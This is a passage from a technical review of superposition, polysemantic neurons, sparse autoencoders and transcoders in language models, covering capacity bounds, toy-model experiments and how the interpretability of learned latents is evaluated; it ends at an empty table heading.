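For directions of length 1, the total squared overlap has an exact lower limit. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products between all pairs of directions. Its *d* diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*, and at most *m* of them are nonzero because the directions lie in an *m*-dimensional space. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the *m* nonzero eigenvalues are all *d*/*m*. That minimum is d²/m. Subtracting the *d* diagonal entries gives

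Σ (**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. For five directions in a plane, the limit is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon attains it, since each direction's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5.

Random directions come close to this limit in a large layer. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the limit is 90,000, and random directions average just under 100,000. A network can reduce the harm further only by choosing which features overlap and with which sign. For example, four features in a plane could lie along two perpendicular lines, with the two features on each line pointing either in opposite directions or in the same direction. Both arrangements have a total squared overlap of 4. A ReLU removes the interference between opposite features, but no readout can separate two features that share a direction.

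Shi and colleagues show that when *d* features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even the best linear readout from *m* dimensions leaves a total error of at least *d* − *m* times the variance of one feature. This is the same error as storing *m* features perfectly and guessing the average for the rest. In the two-feature example, *d* − *m* = 1.

A single linear readout can work for many features if only *k* are active at a time and small errors are acceptable. For *d* features and an error of at most ε on each, a width proportional to k² log(d)/ε² is enough, compared with k log(d/k) for compressed sensing. With a million features, increasing the number active from 10 to 100 multiplies the first width by 100 and the second by about 8. Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that, over part of this range, any linear readout that works for every combination of *k* features needs a width that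 grows nearly quadratically with *k*.

Both widths grow only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer could in principle store exponentially many if *k* stays fixed as *d* grows. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability *p*, the number of active features grows with the total. Elhage and colleagues derive from compressed sensing that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to *m*, with at most about 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per unit, multiplied by an unknown constant. Without the constant, the limit is about 22 features per unit at *p* = 0.01 and 145 at *p* = 0.001. The 1986 account of coarse coding also required sparsity.

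### Two meanings of "distributed"

The claimed advantages of distributed representations include capacity and generalisation, such as when knowledge about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas. Olah argued in 2023 that generalisation comes from composition, which represents items as combinations of independent properties, while capacity comes from superposition. He also argued that the two strategies compete for the same space.

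In a compositional code, an animal's species and colour each have their own directions, so whatever the network learns about one colour applies to every species. Items stored in superposition need not have anything in common. Thorpe's semi-local code for coloured shapes uses only composition, while his highly distributed code uses only superposition.

With a fixed number of units, representing more features leaves fewer patterns for their combinations. Ten binary units have 1,024 patterns, exactly enough to represent ten properties that occur in any combination. They could instead represent 1,024 unrelated items, one at a time, with no patterns left for combinations. Sparse features allow a compromise between these two cases, because combinations that almost never occur leave patterns free for other features. If at most two of d features are ever active together, there are 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2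 cases, so ten units have enough patterns for 44 features. If up to three can be active, they have enough for 18. Even with enough patterns, a simple readout may not be able to separate them.

In 1991 the philosopher Tim van Gelder reviewed the meanings of "distributed" and defined distribution as superposed storage, in which the same resources represent several items at once. He did not think it was enough for a representation to use many units. His definition fits associative memories such as Kohonen's well, because every weight can help to store every pair. It sets no minimum number of items, so two perpendicular features spread over two units would count as superposed. Elhage's group would not count them, because there are no more features than dimensions. Olah mentions such rotated codes as a third, trivial sense of "distributed". Van Gelder's definition does not separate Olah's two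 strategies, since features that combine freely can also share all their units.

### Other causes of mixed neurons

The basic toy model cannot show whether superposition produces polysemantic neurons, because rotating its hidden layer leaves WᵀW, and therefore its output, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer so that the units' axes would matter, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. At moderate sparsity, some neurons represented one feature and others several. When the features were active at most 4% of the time, each feature was represented by a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so every neuron responded to four features.

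Superposition can therefore make neurons polysemantic, and the toy model fits two observations about larger networks. The share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and later layers plausibly detect rarer things. In transformers, neurons in the first neuron layer are often extremely polysemantic, and that layer may have to distinguish rare cases, such as the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes.

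Rotation is one explanation for neurons that respond to several features, since perpendicular features that don't line up with individual neurons can share them without interfering. This explanation is weaker where a ReLU favors aligning features with neurons, but the ten-feature experiment shows that this effect is not always strong enough to align them.

Polysemanticity can also arise by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for every feature and found that some neurons became polysemantic anyway. Random starting weights sometimes favour the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthens both connections. Either noise in the neurons or a penalty on their activity can drive this process. If the neuron's weights for the two features have opposite signs and the features never occur together, a ReLU separates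 them perfectly, so the overlap adds no error for training to correct.

If 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five of the 4,950 pairs of features will share a neuron, and about half of those pairs will have opposite signs. Features that often occur together might share neurons much less often, because their overlap would cause errors. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents accidental overlap as a second cause of polysemanticity alongside superposition, since both can operate in the same network.

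In language models, some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers label a neuron's inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) considers neurons that respond to "bank" in both its financial and river senses. Researchers may count the two senses as unrelated concepts, but the neuron could be responding to the word itself, before later layers work out its meaning. The paper attributes most of the overlap found with standard measures to shared word forms and only a small remainder to superposition. Shared word forms would not explain the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, since that model processes images rather than text.

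A study would establish superposition in the strict sense only if it identified more than *m* features in a layer of *m* units and showed that the network, or a specified type of decoder, can recover them. A list of polysemantic neurons is not enough to show this. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and noise each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

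### Evidence from trained language models

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the Pythia language models with sparse probes, which can use only a few neurons. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee's team tested more than 100 properties. In the early layers, individual neurons responded both to a particular two-word compound and to unrelated sequences of words. For one compound, adding the activities of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. Superposition predicts this pattern, in which a few neurons together identify a feature that each alone leaves ambiguous.

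The middle layers contained more selective neurons, including one for French text. Removing a French neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but a similar removal raised it by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore identify a property well without being very important to the model. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to identify more features than there were neurons. The compound words might also consist of finer features that the probes did not separate.

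Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction about how a model's loss depends on its width, *m*. Evenly spread directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared pairwise overlap of about 1/*m*. In a toy model where nearly all the features are in superposition, most of the loss comes from interference between features, so it should fall roughly as 1/*m*. In open-weight language models, they found that it fell as 1/*m*^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. At that rate, doubling the width would reduce the part of the loss that depends on width by a factor of about 1.9.

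They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the final matrix, which has one direction per token. These directions must overlap, because a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens and the layer has only a few thousand dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that the study did not measure the layers in between, where the features are unknown. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it first appears, since other mechanisms might give a similar exponent. A stronger test would change the interference while keeping the width fixed and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

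Interference might also help explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors. If many features overlap slightly with one readout, small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in that readout. In the toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition appeared. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that 1,000 attacks on a small network all failed when the network had one dimension per feature. For deeper image networks, they found only correlations between attacks and overlap in the final layer. Elhage's group noted that adversarial examples have other credible explanations.

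### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features and reading them back is easier than computing with them, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which could now be negative. The straightforward method needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to one feature. As the features became rarer, the network used shared neurons to compute the absolute values of more of them. When features were active 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic, meaning that it responded to many features.

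In a smaller network, a typical shared neuron had input weights of 2 from feature *a* and −½ from feature *b*, and output weights of ½ to *a* and 2 to *b*. When *a* = 1, the neuron's activity is 2. It sends the correct value of 1 to *a*'s output but also sends 4 to *b*'s output, which should be 0. When *b* = −1, its activity is ½, and it sends the correct 1 to *b*'s output and only ¼ to *a*'s. Nearly all of the interference therefore falls on *b*. A second neuron cancels it by strongly inhibiting *b*'s output whenever *a* is positive, and the output ReLU turns the negative total into zero. This inhibition can make the network miss *b* when both features are present.

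Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of binary features, which is 1 only if both are active. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from each feature in a random subset and a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. A readout tests whether features A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons too, but this has little effect on the average if few features are active.

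The width needed grows only as a power of log *d* if each input feature has its own unit, and roughly as √d if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that the first formula contains log⁸ *d*. For a million features, that term is about 25 billion, so the result gives little information about networks of realistic size.

Adler and Shavit (2024) found a stricter limit for networks that must compute any chosen list of ANDs in any order. A list of *N* different outputs has *N*! possible orders, so the weights must hold about *N* log₂ *N* bits to specify one. Two connected layers of *m* units have m² weights between them. If there are only a few such layers and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *m* must be at least proportional to √(N log N). For a million outputs, a single matrix with one bit per weight would need about 4,300 units. A layer that only stores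 which few of *N* features are active needs a width proportional to log *N*. A network may therefore be able to store far more features than it can compute. However, the limit applies to a whole family of tasks, and a network built for one task with a convenient structure could be smaller.

It is harder to show that trained networks find such methods. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that a fixed matrix in the design had slightly mixed the features, so the task included a linear part as well as the ReLUs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

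Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without mixing. With squared error, the network still handled only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes more heavily than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity pattern to the neurons used by another, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Whether the network computed with shared neurons therefore depended on the loss function.

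Hänni and colleagues showed that a sufficiently wide random layer allows a linear readout of every AND, even without training. Finding a computed feature with a probe in a larger model therefore does not show that training produced it.

### Training superposition away

Elhage and colleagues saw two main ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could use sparse coding to find the overlapping directions after training, or they could train networks without superposition. The second is easy in a toy model, where a penalty on the sum of the hidden activations removes superposition. But the penalty also increases the loss, because the network drops less important features. They expected this increase to be large in language models, which appear to store many facts that come up less than once in a million tokens.

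*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes a way to get more neurons to represent one feature each without using a penalty. The neurons' biases start out negative, which keeps the neurons mostly inactive early in training. The resulting networks were about as monosemantic as the best ones trained with a penalty, with a similar or slightly lower loss. The method changes which solution training reaches without changing which solution is best. This fits the finding by Lecomte and colleagues that some polysemantic neurons depend on the starting weights.

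Anthropic tried changing the activation function in 2022, before the toy-model paper appeared. A softmax linear unit exponentiates every input in a layer, divides each result by their sum, and multiplies each neuron's original input by the resulting fraction. For four neurons with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's output is about 3.8. If the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each output is 0.5, and the vector shrinks to a quarter of its length. The function therefore favours features that use one neuron.

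In blind tests, people found a clear theme in more than half of the neurons in most of these models, compared with about a third in ordinary models. But performance suffered until the researchers added a step that rescales the layer's activities. They suspected that this step let the network amplify small activities again and so keep some features in superposition, which may have made those features harder to find.

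Superposition might be less useful in a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its neurons on each input. An ordinary network spends the same computation on a neuron whether or not it is active, so it is more efficient for each neuron to represent several rare features. In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron for German text uses little computation on French text, so there is less benefit in having it represent other features too. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this. In a related experiment, Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several with fewer connections each, without increasing the number of nonzero weights. Measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, though splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well.

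In 2025, researchers at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons instead of the neurons' activity. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron can receive input from only a few others and send output to only a few. This discourages superposition, because a feature spread over many neurons needs many connections to write and read it. For several simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in computer code, the researchers removed the parts of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were small enough to trace from neuron to neuron, and many of their neurons had a clear role.

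These models were less capable than ordinary ones trained with similar compute. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and readable circuits, but the researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

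## Sparse autoencoders and the evidence for more interpretable features

Anthropic's researchers first tried to train language models whose neurons each had one meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they gave this up. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still responded to several features.

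Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and that a different token follows each. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

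The team instead left the language model unchanged and looked for its features after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a dictionary much as Olshausen and Field's method did for photographs.

### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

A researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text and records one layer's activity pattern, **x**, at each token. The sparse autoencoder turns each pattern into a longer list of numbers, **z**, and rebuilds the pattern from that list:

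**z** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = D**z** + **b**

Each entry of **z** is the activity of one latent. Row *i* of the encoder matrix W_enc holds the weights that turn latent *i* on, and column *i* of the decoder matrix D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D are the dictionary. The vector **b** is a fixed pattern from which every reconstruction starts, and **b**_enc gives each latent its own threshold. Backpropagation adjusts all of these to reduce

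L = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over the recorded patterns. As in Olshausen and Field's objective, the first term is the squared error and the second penalises activity. Researchers usually hold the columns of D at length 1, so that the network cannot lower the penalty just by rescaling.

A small example with three latents for a layer of two units can reuse the three directions from the earlier discussion of sparse coding, which are 120° apart. Let the columns of D be **u**₁ = (1, 0), **u**₂ = (−½, √3/2) and **u**₃ = (−½, −√3/2), let the rows of W_enc be the same three vectors, and set both biases to zero. The activation **x** = (2, 0) contains only the first feature, with strength 2. Its dot products with the three rows are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving **z** = (2, 0, 0), which correctly identifies the active feature and its strength. The decoder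 returns 2**u**₁ = (2, 0), so the error is zero and the penalty is 2λ.

### What one pass misses

The same encoder is wrong when two features are active. Adding 2**u**₁ and 2**u**₂ gives **x** = (1, 1.73), whose dot products with the rows are 1, 1 and −2. The encoder returns (1, 1, 0) instead of (2, 2, 0), so the reconstruction is half as long as **x**.

No other weights or biases would solve this in general. For the first latent to match the first feature's value whether or not another feature is present, its weights would have to be perpendicular to both **u**₂ and **u**₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. An iterative method can find the right values by encoding what the reconstruction left out. The second pass adds (½, ½, 0), the third adds (¼, ¼, 0), and the total approaches the correct (2, 2, 0).

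Bricken and colleagues tried several iterative methods but preferred a sparse autoencoder, which computes features in a single pass, for two reasons. First, it needs little enough compute to be trained on billions of activations, a scale they thought necessary for finding rare features. Second, they worried that an iterative method might be too powerful and recover features that the language model could not extract from its own activations. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same form as a layer of neurons in a transformer, so its ability to separate features should be similar.

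The encoder can partly compensate for overlap between decoder directions if its weights differ from the decoder's. This works like the adjusted keys in a linear memory. For two latents with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the encoder weights (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) make each latent respond only to its own feature. Bricken and colleagues found that when latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights pointed further apart, as in this example. Neel Nanda, who replicated their main results on another one-layer model, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction.

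The limits of a single pass also affect which dictionary the network learns. Costa and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to compare four kinds of one-pass autoencoder with one that unrolls matching pursuit. With ten active elements per image, the iterative version kept improving as its dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its dictionary contained more strongly overlapping elements, but the elements it selected for any given image were less similar to each other. The one-pass versions tended to learn dictionaries whose elements were closer to perpendicular, so they could miss features that have similar directions.

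### Shrinkage and its remedies

The penalty also makes active latents too weak. Suppose that one feature is active with strength *s* and a latent has exactly the right direction. The loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at

z = s − λ/2

With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 gets an activity of 1.8, and a feature of strength 0.2 or less gets an activity of 0. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage but allows more latents to be active.

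Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They ran a trained autoencoder, kept the same latents active, and searched for the activities that best rebuilt the pattern. With the ordinary penalty, these activities were higher on average than those the encoder had chosen. Their alternative, TopK, showed no such bias. It keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the others to zero, so training needs only the squared error.

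JumpReLU instead leaves a latent's total unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. The table shows each function's output for three latents with totals of 2, 0.4 and −1.

| Function | Output | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 0.4, 0) | Varies |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | Varies |
| TopK with *k* = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | Always 1 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | (2, 0, 0) | Varies |

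A bias can remove the weak second latent only by weakening the first. TopK and JumpReLU can remove it without weakening the first, but neither corrects the halved strengths in the two-feature example, because both still use a single pass. JumpReLU is harder to train because its output jumps at the threshold θ, so backpropagation has no useful gradient for θ and researchers have to approximate one. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated the text. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch.

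With TopK, one latent's activity also depends on all the others, which is inconvenient for someone who wants to monitor only a few. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder for GPT-4o, trained with *k* = 64. For monitoring, the researchers replaced TopK with JumpReLU, with one threshold for all latents, set so that 64 were active on average. They could then calculate each latent separately.

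On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders with the same number of active latents, and about as well as a "gated" design that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. They warned against treating the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active latents as the goal, since an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent and reveal nothing about the activations' structure.

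### Recovering known directions

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the method on artificial data, before anyone had good evidence from language models. In *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, they generated vectors as sparse sums of known directions, with more directions than dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on the vectors alone. They measured recovery by finding the dictionary element closest to each true direction and averaging the cosine similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty and enough latents, the autoencoder recovered the directions.

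The test shows that the simple encoder and the approximate training procedure can work when the theory's assumptions hold. It can't show that a language model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, because the researchers built the test data from such sums. It also doesn't show which penalty or dictionary size to use on a real network, where nobody knows the true directions to check the results against.

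### Scoring explanations automatically

Without known directions to compare against, researchers have mostly judged latents by whether a person or a language model can explain when they are active. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for GPT-2's neurons in 2023. One model writes an explanation of a neuron's activity, and another uses the explanation to predict that activity on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

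Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied this procedure to latents. They recorded a latent's activity on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 proposed an explanation based on five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activity on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activity and five random ones. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the latent's activity, and about 0 if they are unrelated to it.

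Such scores varied widely among the first five latents in one dictionary, which were in no particular order. GPT-4 described one latent as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and that description scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which shows that a plausible description can fail to predict when a latent activates.

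The team mainly studied the residual stream of two small Pythia models. The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. The dictionary had twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions. They compared 150 latents with the same number of individual units, random directions, principal components and independent components. In the early layers the latents scored much higher than all of these. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the independent components did about as well, and in the last layer the latents were hardly better than the baselines.

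The team found the individual units no easier to explain than random directions, so they were a weak baseline here, as they were for word vectors. Independent components were a stronger one. In the layers of neurons, where the axes should matter more, many latents were again easier to explain than neurons. But many other latents never became active, which sometimes left fewer working latents than there were neurons in the layer.

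Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones. High scores therefore don't require an overcomplete dictionary and aren't by themselves evidence of superposition. Adding latents mainly improved reconstruction.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They used prompts such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then ran the model on a version of the prompt that named Vanessa instead, and copied the activities of selected latents from that run into the original one. Copying a few latents changed the predictions as much as copying a larger number of principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

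The reconstructions were far from complete. Replacing the residual stream in one layer of the smaller model with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

### Splitting a layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose a harder comparison, the 512 ReLU neurons of a one-layer transformer. One of these neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Of its latents, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They left both groups out of the comparison.

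Adam Jermyn, one of the team, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated examples from 412 intervals across the whole range of activity, not only the strongest responses. He proposed an interpretation and gave points for his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the latent or neuron makes more likely. The median score out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not suggest an interpretation.

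The difference is large, and the blinding makes it more convincing, but it rests on the judgement of one person, an author of the study. Automatic ratings of a larger sample also favoured the latents. Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then used it to predict activity on about 540 tokens, drawn partly from across the activity range. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. In a separate test, Claude used the same explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected from guessing. The autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activity, so it could not have fitted the latents to this test.

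For a few latents, the team could test an interpretation without relying on human judgement. One responded to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its characters. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was most active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small fraction of its examples.

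The latent missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", on which another Arabic latent was active instead. Its activity correlated at 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script. For a latent that responded to DNA sequences, the correlation was 0.8, and most of the disagreements occurred because the program didn't recognise sequences containing spaces. The team chose these examples because they were easy to check, so the examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

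Removing the Arabic latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The team also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the list "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". Interventions like this are called steering. For the latents they tried, the generated text matched their interpretation of the latent. When they repeated the procedure on a second transformer with different starting weights, they found an Arabic latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

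The number of latents for a topic depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 latents, one covered base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and symbols. With 4,096, three did. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded its examples and found that they contained ordinary text. Some of the finer distinctions in a larger dictionary therefore reflect real differences in the input, but it remains unclear how many features the model has.

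Replacing the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. The team thought these figures might exaggerate its understanding of the layer, because not every latent had a clear interpretation and some might still mix meanings at low activity.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Both 2023 studies used models far smaller than those in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents went unused, with 2% of those in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest staying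 inactive over 10 million tokens.

The team found latents for famous people, cities and errors in computer code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the autoencoder was trained only on text. For each of four latents with simple descriptions, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating examples matched the description. Examples that strongly activated a latent always matched well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge and more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. The team also compared randomly chosen latents with neurons, and the latents again received better automatic ratings.

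The most striking result came from steering. When the team fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the latent's direction has a specific effect on the model, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the latent, because such a high value never occurs in normal text. The team also found latents related to deception and dangerous content, and cautioned that a model needs to represent lying to understand text about lies.

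Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. In some of their tests, up to 90% of latents became inactive without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started the encoder with the same weights as the decoder and added a loss term that trained inactive latents to reconstruct what the others missed. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest autoencoder were inactive.

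They also judged latents by measures other than explanation. In GPT-2 small, they removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the scores for possible next tokens. On their measure, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing one unit of the residual stream. They also checked 61 properties that a good dictionary might contain, such as the language of a text, and found that the best single latent predicted them substantially better than the best single unit. Both results generally improved with more latents.

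Their test of how much of GPT-4 the reconstruction preserved was less encouraging. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on the fraction of loss recovered, the kind of measure Bricken's team had used. But that measure compares the reconstruction with wiping out the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues also looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, and reported that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things.

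### What a high score can miss

An explanation can also get a high automatic score even if it is too broad. Suppose a latent is active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation is "the word *stop*". The explanation correctly predicts activity in every fragment that activates the latent. It also wrongly predicts activity wherever else "stop" occurs, but the test may not include those cases. Gao and colleagues give this example from Bills and colleagues, where the overly broad explanation scored highly.

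The problem gets worse as latents get rarer. If a latent is active on one token in 100,000 and its explanation fits one token in 1,000, then the latent is inactive on at least 99% of the tokens that fit. Five random fragments of 64 tokens contain only 0.3 such tokens on average, so the test will usually miss the mistake. Using only random text would be fairer in principle, but with so few fragments the latent would almost never be active. When Cunningham and colleagues scored with random fragments alone, all scores fell sharply, though the latents stayed ahead of the baselines, especially in early layers.

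Gao and colleagues tried explanations that take less compute, made of short token patterns with gaps, and could measure both kinds of error for them. One latent's explanation was right on 97% of the tokens it picked out but covered only 56% of the latent's activity. Another's was right on 6% and covered 5%. Such patterns are too simple to describe an abstract latent, so a low score may reflect the limits of the patterns and not a latent with mixed meanings. The models that wrote English explanations in 2023 also did poorly on patterns that depend on the next or previous token, and they weren't given information about a latent's effect on the output. These weaknesses in the English explanations may partly explain why scores fell in later layers.

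A latent can also have a good explanation but fail to activate on many texts that fit it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this without using a written explanation. A language model reads examples that activate a latent and writes new texts of the same kind, and the researchers check whether the latent activates on them. Many latents that looked interpretable were often inactive on the new texts, and average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. This matters when a latent is used to detect dangerous content, because the usual examples include only texts that activated the latent and so don't show which dangerous texts it misses.

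Scores also need a control. Bricken and colleagues got a higher median automatic score from a transformer with shuffled weights than from the original. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which dictionaries kept close to their random starting directions scored nearly as well as trained ones on several tests.

### Imitating a layer

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity in a layer but not how the layer produced it. Suppose one autoencoder describes the input to a layer of neurons and another describes the output. To find out how an input latent affects an output latent, a researcher has to trace the effect through every neuron in between, and that effect depends on which neurons are active.

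A transcoder replaces the layer with a sparse imitation. It reads the layer's input **x** and predicts its output **y**:

**z** = ReLU(W_enc**x** + **b**_enc)

**ŷ** = D**z** + **b**

Training reduces |**y** − **ŷ**|² plus a sparsity penalty. A transcoder differs from an autoencoder only in its target, but this difference makes connections between layers easier to calculate. If latent *i* in an earlier transcoder has output direction **d**ᵢ and latent *j* in a later one has input weights **w**ⱼ, then *i* adds its activity times **d**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ to the total for *j* along the direct path through the residual stream. The dot product is the same for every text. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used transcoders in 2024 to trace such connections, and found transcoder latents about as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

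Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose reported a clearer difference in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025). They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on the same models and data, and had a language model rate the latents. The rating model judged whether a text or a highlighted token fitted the explanation, which takes much less compute than predicting an activity for every token. The transcoders' latents scored significantly higher. Adding a direct linear path from input to output, so that the latents had to account only for what a linear map could not, improved the transcoders' predictions without lowering their interpretability scores.

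In the same year, Anthropic built transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku with a total of 30 million latents, each of which could contribute to the output of several layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers identified latents for Texas that were active as the model produced this answer. When they replaced these with latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

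This steering test used a change that the interpretation predicted, and the answer was a specific city, so it is better evidence than text that merely drifts towards a topic. But a transcoder learns only to match the layer's output, and it can compute that output differently from the neurons. A readable path through its latents is therefore a hypothesis about the original model that still has to be tested with an intervention.

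## Tests of whether the recovered features are the network's own, 2024 to 2026

Replacing the Texas latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku with latents for California changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Researchers have tested few latents this specifically. Most have only a written explanation and a score for how well it predicts their activity. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence.

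| Level | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
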